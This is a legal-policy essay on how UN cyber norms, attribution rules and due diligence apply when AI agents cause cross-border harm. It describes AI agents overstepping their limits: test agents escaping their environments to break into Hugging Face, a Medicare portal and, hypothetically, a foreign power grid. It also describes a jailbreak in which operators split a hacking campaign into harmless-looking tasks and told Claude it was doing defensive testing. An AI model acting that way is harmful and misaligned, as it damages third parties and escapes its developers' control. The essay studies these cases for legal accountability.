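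In the Medicare case, the US government had nothing to stop by the time Australia knew about the intrusion. To comply with the norm, Australia would have had to notify Washington, and Washington would have had to acknowledge the notice and help check OpenAI's account of the intrusion. There is no public record that either government did so. Australia might argue that the US government had been on notice since 21 July, when OpenAI announced that its models had broken into Hugging Face. That argument is weak under this norm because the guidance concerns awareness of a particular act, not a general danger. It may be stronger under the binding duty that some states think underlies the norm.

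In the grid case, C complies by passing B's request to the hosting company, and A complies by acknowledging B's call and pressing the lab for an answer. But the power returns just as the lab's engineer starts to look, so A could follow the norm fully without shortening the blackout. A's help would still matter if the agent was about to try again.

Like "knowingly", the phrase "internationally wrongful act" is hard to apply here. It means conduct that is attributable to a state and breaches one of that state's obligations, but the lab is a private company. Read strictly, the territory norm doesn't cover the grid case. The experts of 2021 seem to have meant something wider, since they wrote that a state should not permit a "non-State actor" to commit such acts from its territory. The sensible reading is that the norm covers acts that would be wrongful if a state had done them. A's lawyers could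 still insist on the strict reading, and no court exists to settle the meaning of a voluntary norm.

A could also deny that anyone used its territory. If the model ran on the lab's own computers in A and sent commands through C, the activity used both countries' territory. But if the lab copied everything to the rented servers in C and left the agent running there, the activity came from C. The norm would then apply most clearly to C, whose government has no authority over the lab's staff and had never heard of the test.

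### Damage to critical infrastructure

ICT4Peace (2019), a Swiss-based foundation, regarded the limits on harmful cyber operations as the most significant advance in the 2015 report. The restraint norm is the clearest of these limits, but it hardly applies to accidents. A falls short of it only if A conducted or knowingly supported the activity, the activity breached A's legal obligations, and the damage was intentional.

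None of this describes the lab's test. The agent chose to send the commands that opened the switches, but the norm concerns the purposes of governments. Even if A's own AI safety institute had run the test, A would have conducted the activity without intending the damage. B's one remaining textual argument is that the norm also covers activity that "otherwise impairs" the operation of critical infrastructure, and the sentence leaves unclear whether that impairment must be intentional too. The norm did not apply in the Medicare case because the portal was not on Australia's list of critical infrastructure and the agent did not damage it.

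The protection norm has no such gaps, because a state should secure its power grid against every kind of threat. The 2021 guidance also covers restoring service afterwards and grading incidents by seriousness. B could comply by restricting remote logins, requiring a second person to approve dangerous switching operations, and making sure engineers can take manual control. Australia could have done more to secure the Medicare portal, though strictly the norm did not apply because the portal was not on its list.

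Neither expert report excuses one state from helping because another had poor security. A might still cite this norm against B and argue, perhaps correctly, that a well-defended grid would have kept the agent out.

The assistance norm is the one B most needs. It covers requests for general help and requests that the other state act against malicious activity coming from its territory. Under the United Nations guidance, a state should give whatever help it has the capacity to provide and can reasonably offer, but it does not have to guarantee a result. The experts suggested standard forms on which the state receiving a request could confirm receipt and say what help it would give and when.

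This norm would not have covered the Medicare portal either. In the grid case, the word "malicious" is hard to interpret. If it refers to motive, A should help B against an attack by criminals, but the norm gives A no reason to help with an accident caused by its own company, which is absurd. The word makes more sense as a description of what B can observe, which is an intruder operating its switches without permission. B can avoid most of this argument by asking for help before anybody knows the cause.

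A standard form could help here if it had a box for "cause unknown". It could also include a request for the receiving state to find any AI lab using an address listed on the form, and to have the agent stopped and its records kept. A diplomat who knew nothing about AI could then pass on a request that a lab's engineer would understand.

### Products and software flaws

Several of the norms matter mainly once an incident has begun. The supply chain norm applies earlier and is the best textual basis for asking a home state to regulate its labs. In 2021, the experts suggested that states require suppliers to build in safety and security throughout a product's life, and that they consider independent certification. For example, A could require labs to run hacking tests on networks with no outside connection, and have an inspector check that they do.

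It is uncertain whether the norm goes that far. Its stated aim is that "end users" can trust what they buy, and the model in the Medicare case was an internal experiment with no customers. The norm also covers the spread of malicious tools, but a research agent is not malicious by design, even if it can break into a server. The United States could have complied in spirit by requiring labs to keep such agents off the live internet, a step OpenAI later took on its own initiative. But the phrase "reasonable steps" leaves the choice of measures to the home state, so Australia could hardly claim that the US government had violated the norm by not imposing that requirement.

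The vulnerabilities norm partly worked in the Medicare case, because Services Australia had an inbox for reports of flaws and OpenAI used it. The experts who wrote the norm would probably fault OpenAI's 29-day wait, since the guidance stresses timely disclosure. In the grid case, the lab's records would show exactly how the agent got in. If other countries use the same control software, A should encourage the lab to give the details quickly to B and to the software's maker. The experts also proposed legal protection for security researchers, but they probably did not mean to include a company whose agent broke in by accident.

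None of the eleven norms clearly asks a state to tell a victim about a break-in, which is different from reporting a flaw. The 2021 guidance describes how a victim should notify the state where an intrusion began, but not how a government should notify the victim when it learns that an agent on its territory has broken into a foreign system. The norms on general cooperation and exchange of information come closest, but they are too vague to establish that a state should contact the victim. For incidents like the Medicare breach, this is probably the largest gap in the norms.

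### Response teams

The response team norm forbids states from harming one another's teams or using their own for malicious activity abroad. If the lab's agent damaged the systems of B's team while looking for a way around a block, A would not have breached the norm, because A neither did this nor knowingly supported it. The ban on malicious activity abroad is more relevant. C could invoke it against B if B's team broke into the server in C to stop the agent.

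No response team was harmed in the Medicare case. But Australia's national team belongs to the Australian Signals Directorate, which also collects intelligence, and a foreign lab might hesitate to send detailed logs to an intelligence agency. The experts stressed that states should respect the independence of such teams. Australia could reassure the lab by publicly promising, as the experts recommended, that its team will not take part in malicious activity.

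### Norms for states when a company acts

In the Medicare case, OpenAI chose how to train the model, when to search its records and whom to email. None of these choices could violate a UN norm, because the norms address states. They affect a lab only if its home state writes them into law, or at least presses the lab to follow them. The 2021 experts encouraged governments to work with the private sector, but a harmed state cannot rely on another government to have done so.

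This also limits what B can complain about under the norms. B can object that A ignored a notice or refused to help, but to object that the lab ran a reckless test, it must also show what A's government should have done about it.

### From a temporary working group to a permanent forum

The expert groups were small, and many states wanted a say. From 2021 to 2025, the UN discussed the norms in a working group open to all its members and chaired by Burhan Gafoor of Singapore. On 11 July 2025, the group adopted its final report, *Developments in the field of information and telecommunications* (United Nations, 2025), by consensus.

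It contains little about AI. States noted that AI models had made malicious activity easier, for example through AI-generated malware and deepfakes. They also said they need to ensure the safety and security of AI systems and their training data. The safety remark could cover an agent that accidentally breaks into a foreign system, but the passage does not mention such a case. *AI In Cyber And The UN's Role In Competitive Global Disorder* records that the United States and Israel opposed covering AI in detail because they considered it outside the group's mandate, while the European Union and several developing countries wanted to give it priority.

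The working group did not add to the eleven norms, but states agreed that they could develop more over time. They left several proposals, and a voluntary checklist for applying the existing norms, to the group's successor, the Global Mechanism. Digital Watch's *UN launches Global Mechanism on ICT security, elects chair for 2026–2027* (2026) describes it as a permanent UN forum with yearly plenary sessions, two thematic groups and a review conference every five years.

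The Global Mechanism's decisions in 2026 have mostly been about procedure. In March, states elected Egriselda López of El Salvador as chair. The first plenary met from 20 to 24 July, and OpenAI took responsibility for the Hugging Face intrusion on 21 July, the plenary's second day. Delegates described AI as a "force multiplier" that finds flaws faster, speeds up attacks and helps less skilled attackers, according to UNIDIR's *Global Mechanism on ICTs in the Context of International Security* (2026). These dangers come from people misusing AI. Some delegations also asked the forum not to duplicate UN discussions of AI governance held elsewhere, which could leave no forum clearly responsible for accidents caused by AI agents.

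The thematic groups are due to hold their first meetings from 7 to 11 December 2026. One group, led by Australia and Egypt, will discuss how new technology affects critical infrastructure. It would give a harmed state a very good opportunity to propose guidance on accidents, but anything the group produces would go to the 2027 plenary, where states decide by consensus. Global Partners Digital (2026), a civil society organisation, warns that progress could be slow and the results weak if states take consensus to mean unanimity. States also disagree on the form any new rule should take. Armenia told the United Nations plenary in July that states could add voluntary norms where appropriate, while Russia wants binding treaties.

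### How much the norms are worth

Supporters value the norms for showing governments what others expect of them. UNIDIR (2026) credits the norms with making state behaviour more predictable, and the experts of 2015 wrote that they help other countries assess a state's activities and intentions. B can also use wording from the norms, which A has already endorsed, to ask A to acknowledge a notice and respond to a request for help. A would have to explain a refusal to other governments.

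Critics reply that A faces no consequences if it refuses. ICT4Peace points out that because the norms are voluntary, each state decides whether to comply. No UN body checks whether states follow the norms, and *AI In Cyber And The UN’s Role In Competitive Global Disorder* finds little accountability for violating them. Meyer (2026), in *Global Cyber Security*, adds that technology and great-power rivalry have outpaced efforts to write norms.

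At the end of the July plenary, Russia complained of "baseless accusations" by other delegations. Ukraine answered that states publicly name those responsible to protest jointly against malicious behaviour, according to the United Nations transcript. The norms gave the two sides a common subject to argue about, but nobody at the meeting had the task of deciding who was right.

The critics' argument is strongest when a government has ordered an attack, since that government has already decided to ignore the norms. It is weaker in the grid case, because A did not want the blackout and has a strong interest in convincing B that it was an accident. The experts of 2021 observed that a state can reduce the risk of escalation by offering help. This would require little more from A than some telephone calls and a difficult conversation with the lab, so a voluntary norm may be enough to get A to do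 it.

Appealing to the norms is unlikely to be enough once cooperation goes against A's interests. If B wants A to hand over records that show the lab was careless, or to contribute to the US$300 million, A has a strong incentive to point out that the norms are voluntary. B would then need to show that A had broken a rule that binds it.

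## When the act counts as the act of a state, and which rule it breaks

To make a claim against A under binding law, B has to show that A committed an internationally wrongful act. The International Law Commission, a UN body of legal experts that writes down and develops international law, sets out two requirements for such an act in *Responsibility of States for Internationally Wrongful Acts* (2001). The conduct must be attributable to A, and it must breach an obligation that A owed to B.

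Its articles are not a treaty. The UN General Assembly took note of them in December 2001 and has commended them to governments several times since, but it has not decided to make them one. Courts still rely on them, and the United Nations' *Materials on the Responsibility of States for Internationally Wrongful Acts* (2012) records 154 instances, up to January 2010, in which international courts, tribunals and other bodies referred to them. A would probably accept the articles' authority and argue about what they mean for an AI agent.

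The articles don't contain the obligations, so B must find one in a treaty or customary law. The size of B's loss does not help it here. Boutin points out in *State responsibility in relation to military applications of artificial intelligence* that state responsibility requires a broken rule but not necessarily any damage.

### Whose acts are the state's

Five of the articles matter most for an AI incident.

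| Article | Whose conduct counts as the state's | Example |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | Organs of the state, such as ministries, courts and armed forces | A government institute runs a hacking test |
| 5 | A person or body that national law empowers to exercise governmental authority, while using that power | A private company guards a state prison |
| 7 | Such an organ, person or body acting officially, even if it exceeds its authority or disobeys instructions | A soldier fires after an order to hold fire |
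| 8 | People who in fact act on the state's instructions, or under its direction or control | A ministry hires hackers to enter a foreign network |
| 11 | Anyone whose conduct the state later acknowledges and adopts as its own | A government decides to keep hostages whom students have seized |

The act does not count as a state's in either test case. OpenAI is a private company, and training a model on questions about skin medicines is not an exercise of governmental authority. There is no sign that US officials told the company to do it, and the US government has not adopted the intrusion as its own. Even if Australia proved every detail of what the agent did, it could not show that the United States had broken into the portal. The act in the grid case cannot be attributed to A either, because the lab ran the test for its own purposes and A's government knew nothing about it.

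The lab's act does not count as A's just because the lab has its headquarters in A, pays tax there and follows A's regulations. According to the Commission's commentary, even a state-owned company's conduct is not the state's unless the company exercises governmental authority or the state directs it. B may still complain that A failed to prevent the lab's act, but that complaint is about A's own conduct.

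The case for holding C responsible is even weaker. Australia's government paper *Case studies on the application of international law in cyberspace* describes a hypothetical defence ministry that routes an operation through servers in another country without that country's knowledge. The ministry's state is responsible for the operation, not the country where the servers are located.

Unlike OpenAI, the UK's AI Security Institute is part of a government department, so its tests are the conduct of the United Kingdom under Article 4. Its agents reportedly breached GitHub's terms of use during a test, but breaching a website's terms of use is not a wrong against another state. If one of those agents had broken into a foreign ministry's server, the ministry's government would have had little trouble attributing the intrusion to the UK.

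### A lab that works for its government

Labs also sell their services to governments, and a contract can change whether a lab's act counts as the state's. Under Article 8, it does if the lab acted on the state's instructions, under its direction, or under its control. Instructions are the simplest ground to apply, because an official either told the lab to carry out the act or did not. Control is a matter of degree, and international courts have disagreed about how much a state must have.

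Álvarez Ortega (2015) traces the disagreement to a case that Nicaragua brought against the United States, which had financed, trained, armed and helped to organise the contras, rebels fighting Nicaragua's government. In 1986 the International Court of Justice (ICJ), the UN's court for disputes between states, applied two tests. Under the stricter test, a group counts as part of the state if it depends on the state completely, which the contras did not. Under the "effective control" test, the state must control the particular operations in which the violations happen. The ICJ found that US support, however extensive, did not prove that the United States had directed the contras' abuses. It did hold the United States responsible for what its own agencies had done, including arming the contras and laying mines in Nicaraguan waters.

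The UN's criminal tribunal for the former Yugoslavia found this too demanding. In 1999 its appeals chamber had to decide whether the Bosnian Serb army had been acting for Yugoslavia, in the case of Duško Tadić, a Bosnian Serb convicted of crimes against civilians. It adopted a test of "overall control". A state has overall control of an organised armed group if it equips or finances the group and also helps to plan its general activity, even if it does not order each operation.

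The ICJ rejected that test for state responsibility in its 2007 ruling on Bosnia's case against Serbia over the genocide at Srebrenica. The court kept the effective control test, found no proof that Serbia had directed the killings, and therefore did not attribute them to Serbia. Effective control is the safer test for B to prepare for, because a claim between states is more likely to reach the ICJ than a criminal tribunal.

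Suppose A's defence ministry pays the lab for an agent that finds weaknesses in grid software, and the agent escapes during a trial and cuts B's power. If the ministry only provides money, its position resembles US funding of the contras, and the power cut is not A's act under either test. If its officers also help plan the trial programme, B could argue for overall control, although the tribunal devised that test for armed groups, not companies. To show effective control, B would need evidence that the ministry controlled the trial that went wrong, for example by choosing the target software, approving the network connection and deciding when to start.

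A ministry might also lawfully instruct the lab to have its agent attack a replica of a grid, and the agent might then attack the real one. In its commentary on Article 8, the Commission says that a state giving lawful instructions does not generally assume the risk that they will be carried out unlawfully. It suggests asking whether the unlawful conduct was incidental to the mission or clearly went beyond it. A would say that attacking a foreign grid went far beyond a test on a replica. B could answer that the agent did what the ministry had ordered it built to do, which was to break into grids. B's answer is stronger if the ministry knew that the replica was connected to the internet, and rather weak if the lab had promised that it was not.

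The result could be different under Article 5. Suppose A's law gives the lab a public power, such as defending government networks and disconnecting attackers. If the lab's agent cuts off B's grid while using that power, A is responsible even if the lab exceeded its authority, because Article 7 applies to bodies covered by Article 5. Article 7 does not apply to contractors covered only by Article 8. B would therefore want to see the contract and the law authorizing it, but A may classify both.

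### An agent that exceeds its orders

If A's army runs the agent, the soldiers who deploy it are an organ of the state. States have long accepted responsibility for soldiers who disobey orders. The Commission's commentary, reproduced in part by the International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC), cites a 1977 treaty that makes a party to a war responsible for all acts of its armed forces, including acts contrary to orders.

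An AI agent is not a soldier, however, and lawyers disagree about why its acts should count as the state's. Boutin starts from the fact that the Commission's articles speak throughout of human conduct. She then argues that this conduct must have caused or contributed to the breach. An operator who watches a fast, opaque system may have no real chance to change what it does, so the operator's conduct may not be a sufficient basis. Boutin therefore looks to the people who decided to adopt and deploy the system, and distinguishes four situations:

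- A soldier uses image recognition as an aid and can also see the target. The soldier's own acts are the basis for attribution.
- An air defence system fires by itself once someone has switched it on. The basis is the decision to activate it and the limits its commanders set.
- A system recommends targets and a human approves them. If the approval is a formality, the basis moves to those who chose the system.
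- A future system acts beyond human control, perhaps as an independent and even sentient being. The link to any human may then be too weak.

Today's agents are like the air defence system because a person has to start them. On Boutin's account, A is responsible for the power cut because its officers decided to deploy the agent, even though none of them chose B's grid as the target.

Gaeta (2024), in *Who Acts When Autonomous Weapons Strike*, reaches the same result but rejects the reasoning, arguing that attribution does not depend on causation. Roberto Ago, who designed the Commission's rules on attribution, described attribution as a legal operation that has nothing to do with natural causality. A state is an organisation and can act only through people, so attribution depends on whether those people were performing a function of the state. If they were, and they used an AI system to do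 it, what the system did is the state's act, even if they did not intend it.

Gaeta also finds Boutin's four situations inconsistent. The decision to deploy counts as a close enough cause when an air defence system fires by itself, but as too remote when the system is more advanced, and Gaeta finds it hard to see why. Gaeta fears that states would exploit the difference by blaming an unlawful attack on software that nobody can explain.

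In Verfassungsblog's *Who Let the Bots Out* (2024), Rohit Gupta also calls causation the wrong basis but is less confident about the outcome. He argues that Article 7 covers the commander who approved the system but not the system itself, because the articles apply only to humans. If a fully autonomous system went beyond its mandate, there might be no human act to attribute. In *Military Artificial Intelligence and the Principle of Distinction* (2022), Magdalena Pacholska proposed solving this problem by treating such weapon systems as agents of the state, much like its organs. Gupta replies that current law offers no basis for this, and he would rely instead on the state's duty to prevent harm.

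Gaeta has the better argument on the law as it stands. According to the Commission's commentary, attribution rests on legal criteria and not merely on a factual causal link. Her view also means nobody has to decide how independent a machine is, which B could hardly establish about another country's secret military software. But she and Boutin are partly discussing different machines. Gaeta means weapons that operate without supervision, some of which already exist, while Boutin's last situation is speculative. Contrary to what Gupta suggests, Boutin does not free the state of responsibility in that situation. She says lawyers could treat the machine as acting under the state's control within Article 8, although she dislikes this because it comes close to giving machines legal personality. She concludes that military AI creates no gap in state responsibility.

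Causation still matters in other parts of the case. B has to show that the agent's commands opened the switches, rather than a storm or a faulty relay. Gaeta accepts that causation is harder to establish when a state is accused of failing to act, and that some rules require a causal link before there is a breach.

Neither theory helps attribute a private lab's act to a state. OpenAI decided to deploy the agent in the Medicare case, and its staff were not performing a function of the United States. Moving responsibility from the machine to the people who deployed it therefore shifts it to the company, but not to the United States.

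### A government that approves afterwards

A government can also make a private act its own after the event. The leading example is the seizure of the US embassy in Tehran by Iranian students in November 1979. In 1980 the ICJ found no proof that the students had acted for Iran when they stormed the building. But Ayatollah Khomeini, the country's leader, then approved the occupation and announced that the hostages would stay until the United States met certain demands. The Court treated the occupation from then on as an act of Iran. It held Iran separately responsible for failing to protect the embassy.

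Article 11 grew out of that judgment. Under Article 11, a state is responsible for conduct only to the extent that it acknowledges the conduct and adopts it "as its own". The Commission distinguishes this from mere approval.

In the grid case, A's foreign minister could say that an agent from A caused the power cut, that the government regrets it and that officials are helping B to investigate. This would acknowledge what happened without adopting the agent's conduct as A's own, so A has no legal reason to avoid calling B promptly to express sympathy. A minister who said that B had deserved the power cut would come closer to adopting the conduct, but would probably still only be expressing approval. A would adopt it if it learned that the agent was still inside B's grid and ordered the lab to keep it there as a bargaining chip. The agent's continued presence would then be A's act.

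The US government has made no public statement that comes close to adopting the Medicare intrusion as its own. OpenAI's apology does not count as adoption either, because a company cannot adopt conduct on behalf of a state.

### When a state uses another country's model

The espionage campaign that Anthropic reported in November 2025, and traced to a Chinese state-sponsored group, is almost the reverse of the Medicare case. The operators used Anthropic's Claude model to target about thirty organisations, including technology companies, banks, chemical manufacturers and government agencies, and got into a small number of them. They split the work into small tasks that looked harmless and told the model it was working for a security firm doing defensive tests. Humans chose the targets and made a few other decisions, such as whether to move from reconnaissance to breaking in.

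If Anthropic is right, the model's autonomy does not prevent attribution. The operators picked the victims and wanted the result, so their use of Claude was legally no different from their use of any other hacking tool. Claude's American origin does not make the United States the responsible state. Anthropic had not agreed to help and shut the accounts down, and nothing suggests that the US government knew about the operation while it was under way.

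"State-sponsored" is a term from the security industry, and it doesn't match any one of the Commission's articles. If the hackers were intelligence officers, their acts would count as the state's under Article 4. If they were private hackers whom an agency sent after particular targets, their acts would fall under Article 8. If they only received government money, or later sold the government what they stole, their acts might fall under neither article, as the contras' abuses did. Anthropic's public account doesn't make clear which of these cases applies. A victim state bringing a legal claim would need to find out, probably from its own intelligence agencies.

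It would also have to name a rule that China had broken. Haataja (2024), in *Autonomous Cyber Capabilities and International Law on the Use of Force*, a paper for the Australian Army Research Centre, notes that states generally consider cyber espionage lawful if it has little or no other effect. A state may therefore break no rule with a deliberate espionage operation, but may break one if an agent it is running accidentally blacks out a city.

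### Sovereignty, intervention and force

Three rules of international law are the main candidates. All of them bind states, so they matter only once B has established attribution.

Sovereignty is a state's supreme authority within its territory. Sending a military aircraft through another state's airspace without consent violates that state's sovereignty. States agree that sovereignty extends to computers on their territory, but they are divided on whether a hacker sitting abroad can violate it.

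The United Kingdom holds that sovereignty is only a principle from which other rules follow. On that view, an intrusion from abroad is lawful unless it amounts to intervention or force, or breaks another specific rule. A 2017 memorandum by the US Department of Defense took the same view, though Haataja writes that the United States has since moved away from it. By 2024 a growing number of states had taken the opposite view, that sovereignty is itself a rule that a cyber operation can break. They include France, Germany, the Netherlands, Finland, Switzerland, Iran and New Zealand.

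These states disagree about how serious an intrusion must be to count as a violation. The French and Iranian positions suggest that any unauthorised entry is a violation. New Zealand says that some intrusions are not, even if they have effects on its territory. Most accept that physical damage, injury to people or interference with government functions is enough. If a US agency had been running the agent in the Medicare case, the break-in would have been a violation under France's approach as soon as the agent got in. It probably would not have been one under New Zealand's approach, because the agent disrupted nothing.

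An unintended act can violate sovereignty. The *Tallinn Manual 2.0*, an influential but non-binding study by a group of international lawyers, takes this position, and Haataja agrees. Both follow the Commission's general approach that a state's intention matters only if the particular rule requires it.

The rule against intervention prohibits coercive interference in matters that a state is entitled to decide freely, such as its political and economic system. In one of Australia's scenarios, a foreign defence ministry objects to a new tax law and disables the tax office's computers until the government has to postpone the law indefinitely. That could be a prohibited intervention because the ministry was trying to force a change of policy.

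Lawyers disagree about what coercion means. Most of the *Tallinn Manual* experts thought an act is coercive only if it is designed to make a state do something or refrain from doing it. A minority thought it was enough for the state to lose control of the matter, and Australia's official definition is similar. A six-hour blackout in B might fit the broader definition, because B's government cannot decide who gets electricity while it lasts. Haataja treats intent as part of the rule, which seems right, because otherwise any accident that disrupted a public service could count as an attempt to dictate policy.

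Article 2(4) of the UN Charter prohibits the threat or use of force. To decide whether a cyber operation counts as force, many states compare its "scale and effects" with those of conventional weapons. An operation that kills people or destroys property would probably qualify. The best-known example is Stuxnet, a malicious program discovered in 2010 and reportedly built by the United States and Israel. It worked without live human control because its target, Iran's uranium enrichment plant in Natanz, was not connected to the internet. It damaged about 1,000 centrifuges there, and lawyers generally consider the attack a use of force.

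Stuxnet also spread to computers in other countries, where it did no damage. Haataja argues that if it had wrecked machines there by mistake, that would also have been a use of force, since the prohibition does not generally require intent. It would not have been intervention, because nobody wanted to coerce those countries. Haataja reaches the same conclusions about a hypothetical "AI Stuxnet" that receives only a goal and works out its own method. The AI version is more likely to do something unexpected, but its builders would be responsible for that too.

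Some formulas leave more room for intent. Australia's official position is to consider the "intended or reasonably expected" consequences of a cyber operation. A government could use those words to argue that an unforeseeable disaster was not a use of force. Marques, a researcher in law and cybersecurity at Leeds Law School, argues that opaque AI makes intentions harder to prove, so lawyers should look at effects, causation and what the state could reasonably have expected when it deployed the system.

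A careless state has little scope to argue that it could not have foreseen its AI system's failure. Marques would hold the state responsible for predictable failures if it had not tested or supervised the system properly, with an exception mainly for unprecedented manipulation by an outsider. Since the Hugging Face intrusion, an army could hardly argue that it could not have foreseen that a hacking agent might leave its test environment.

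### The grid case with A's army in charge

Suppose A's army, not a private lab, runs the agent and orders it to practise on a replica of a power grid. The agent leaves the replica, enters B's real grid and causes the same power cut as the lab's agent did, though no officer wanted this to happen.

Attribution is now straightforward, because the army is an organ of A, its officers deployed the agent as part of their work, and Article 7 prevents A from escaping responsibility by citing the orders. On Boutin's reasoning, the decision to deploy also makes the agent's conduct attributable to A. Whether A has broken a rule depends on what the agent did in B and, in one variation, on why it did so.

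| What A's agent does in B | Sovereignty, if it is a rule | Intervention | Use of force |
|---|---|---|---|
| Enters the grid's software and changes nothing | Yes on the French approach, probably not on New Zealand's | No | No |
| Cuts the power for six hours but breaks nothing | Probably | No | Doubtful |
| Destroys transformers, or causes deaths in hospitals | Yes | No | Probably |
| Cuts the power for six hours on orders, to make B drop a tax law | Probably | Yes | Doubtful |

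Sovereignty is B's best claim. A might say that the six-hour power cut caused no physical damage and that the grid belongs to a company, not the government. But traffic lights, water pumps and public offices all need electricity, so B should be able to show that the cut interfered with government functions. If A shares the British view, it will reply that there is no rule of sovereignty to break. Provided that the cut was not a use of force, A would then be admitting that its army caused US$300 million of loss in another country while denying that it had done anything unlawful, which would be awkward to defend in public.

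The claim that A used force is weaker. Australia's position helps B because it counts damage to a state's critical infrastructure or its functioning. But in Australia's own example, the operation destroys military servers that would take months to replace, and Australia says only that this "may" be a use of force. A six-hour interruption is much less serious. B's case would be much stronger if people had died.

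The classification matters because a state that suffers an "armed attack" may use force in self-defence, within the limits of necessity and proportionality. Most states reserve the term for the gravest uses of force, but the United States holds that any unlawful use of force is enough. By the time B knows what happened, the power is back. If the agent is also off B's network, B has no attack left to repel, and a military response would be very hard to justify. The risk of a military response is greatest during the blackout, when B can see a foreign army's software operating B's switches but cannot yet tell that nobody ordered it.

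A might also plead *force majeure*. Under Article 23, a breach is not wrongful if an irresistible force or an unforeseen event beyond the state's control made it materially impossible to comply. Verfassungsblog predicts that states will try this defence with opaque AI systems, but Gaeta doubts that they could easily meet its conditions. A state cannot use the defence if it caused the situation or accepted the risk of it. A's army built an agent that could break into power grids and switched it on, so A would struggle to argue that what followed was beyond its control.

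## What the home state owes to prevent harm

When a private lab's agent cuts off B's power, A may have broken its own duty of due diligence, which is to take reasonable steps to prevent such harm. This is a duty of conduct, so A complies if it took proper care, even if the blackout still happened, and breaches the duty if it did much less than a careful government would have done. The lab's act does not count as an attack by A, whether or not A met its duty.

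The ICJ did not attribute the Srebrenica killings to Serbia, but it held Serbia responsible for doing nothing to prevent them despite its influence over the killers. The duty to prevent them came from the Genocide Convention. B has to rely on more general rules for a power cut, and those rules developed from disputes about smoke, mines and a river.

### Where the duty comes from

In the 1920s and 1930s, sulphur dioxide from a privately owned smelter at Trail, in British Columbia, drifted into the US state of Washington and damaged crops and trees. Canada and the United States took the dispute to arbitration. In 1941 the Trail Smelter tribunal held that a state may not let anyone use its territory in a way that causes serious damage by fumes in another country, if the damage is shown by clear and convincing evidence. It held Canada responsible for the smelter's conduct and set limits on emissions.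 The decision suits the case of a country harmed by another's AI system because the smelter's owners did not intend to harm anyone. It is a weaker precedent than it looks because Canada had agreed by treaty to let the tribunal decide on compensation.

The Corfu Channel case concerned a more obvious danger. On 22 October 1946, two British destroyers struck mines in Albanian waters, and 45 sailors died. According to *Corfu Channel Case (Merits)*, the ICJ's summary of its judgment, the judges never established who had laid the mines and found no proof of Britain's claim that Yugoslav ships had done it with Albania's help. They still held Albania responsible, by 11 votes to 5, because it must have known about the mines and had warned nobody. B could likewise win without proving who ran the agent if it showed that the agent operated from A and that A knew.

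In the Pulp Mills case, Argentina complained that Uruguay had authorised two mills on a shared river. In 2010 the ICJ held that Uruguay had broken its duty to inform the river's joint commission before authorising the mills. The court found no proof that the one working mill had polluted the river unlawfully, and the mill stayed open. It also said that due diligence requires both suitable rules and vigilance in enforcing them, including against private companies. A could therefore have a good law on AI testing and still be in breach if nobody checked whether labs obeyed it.

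The International Law Commission's 2001 articles on preventing transboundary harm cover lawful activities that carry a risk of significant harm abroad "through their physical consequences", including a low probability of disaster. Under the articles, the home state should require prior authorisation for these activities, assess the risk, notify the countries likely to suffer harm, and warn them of an emergency without delay. Like the Commission's articles on state responsibility, they are not a treaty.

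The four sources contain two somewhat different duties. Corfu Channel requires a state to deal with harmful acts that it knows about. Trail Smelter and the 2001 articles require it to control risky activities, even if everyone involved means well. Costa Rica treats the two as separate obligations, and B should rely on both. Most governments follow Corfu Channel in their statements about cyberspace and have hackers in mind, but a badly contained test is closer to the facts of Trail Smelter than to those of Corfu Channel.

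### The argument against A

B has to establish five things:

1. The duty binds A in cyberspace.
2. The harm was serious enough.
3. A knew about the danger, or should have known.
4. A could have done something about it.
5. What A did fell short of reasonable care.

A has to defeat only one of them.

### Does the duty bind A?

CCDCOE's *Due diligence* collects what governments had said up to 2024. It is an entry in a legal database that CCDCOE, a NATO-affiliated cyber defence centre, maintains with partners.

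| Is the duty binding in cyberspace? | Who holds this view | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Yes | The African Union, Austria, Costa Rica, the Czech Republic, Denmark, France, Germany, Ireland, Italy, Japan, the Netherlands, Norway, Romania, Sweden, Switzerland | The Netherlands calls it an obligation "in its own right" |
| Unsettled | Canada, New Zealand, Singapore | New Zealand is "not yet convinced" |
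| No | Israel, the United Kingdom, the United States | The United States has not found the state practice that a general duty would require |

A later survey by two lawyers, Agnes Kasper and Karine Veersalu, found that by early 2026 most NATO members regarded the duty as binding, but Britain and the United States did not (summarised in ComplexDiscovery's *NATO allies converge on the law of cyber operations*). This split is a serious problem for harmed states because OpenAI, Anthropic and Google are based in the United States.

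Britain argues that because governments put the duty into a list of voluntary norms, they cannot yet have accepted it as law. Canada, which is undecided, replies that agreeing on a voluntary norm does not rule out a binding one. Britain's position is also a little awkward, since it won the Corfu Channel case on the basis of this duty. Britain objects to the duty only in cyberspace, while the United States denies that a general duty exists at all, although it won the Trail Smelter arbitration.

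Israel gives a better reason for caution. It warns against borrowing from environmental law because a government usually controls or at least oversees the source of environmental harm, such as a power plant, while cyberspace is mostly private and decentralised. This argument is persuasive for hackers, who could be anywhere, but much less so for AI labs. A frontier lab has a registered office, well-known managers and enormous computing bills, so a government can find it at least as easily as a power plant.

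The *Tallinn Manual 2.0* reports unanimous agreement among its experts that the duty binds states in cyberspace. But it interprets the duty as requiring a state only to stop harmful operations, not to take general precautions against them. On that view, A almost certainly did not breach the duty in the grid case, because the power was back before A's government knew enough to stop anything. Ireland, however, sees a limited duty to prevent harm, and Austria expects every state to build up a minimum capacity in advance. The disagreement about prevention may therefore matter more to B than the one about whether the duty is binding.

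China, the other main home of AI labs, wrote in 2021 that no state "shall knowingly allow" others to use its territory, or facilities and data under its government's control, for activities that undermine national security or interests. The statement set no minimum level of harm. If A were China, B could cite the statement against it.

Human rights law is another possible basis for a duty to prevent harm. *Confronting Catastrophic Risk* (2025) argues that the right to life obliges states to address threats from AI developed on their territory, even if the people at risk live abroad. It relies partly on the Inter-American Court of Human Rights, which has said that states can be responsible for significant environmental damage outside their borders. The argument would cover the grid case if the blackout endangered hospital patients, but not lost revenue or harm to a statistics portal. Governments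 also disagree about how far their human rights obligations extend abroad.

### Is the harm serious enough?

No government treats every cross-border nuisance as a breach of the duty to prevent harm. The Netherlands requires "sufficiently serious adverse consequences", and Denmark excludes inconveniences and minor disruptions. The Medicare breach does not meet this threshold, since the agent took little of value and interrupted no public service.

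The grid case probably meets the threshold for serious harm. The Czech Republic counts interference with critical infrastructure even without physical damage, and Japan gives damage to such infrastructure as an example. The outage also hit two million customers at once, which weakens any reply from A that storms regularly cut power for six hours and that US$150 a customer is bearable.

A might also point out that the 2001 articles cover only harm through physical consequences, which suits an explosion at a chemical plant better than a stream of data. But B can reasonably argue that the consequences here were physical, because the agent's commands opened switches, which stopped pumps and traffic lights. Costa Rica would extend the duty to non-physical harm, in which case B wouldn't need this argument.

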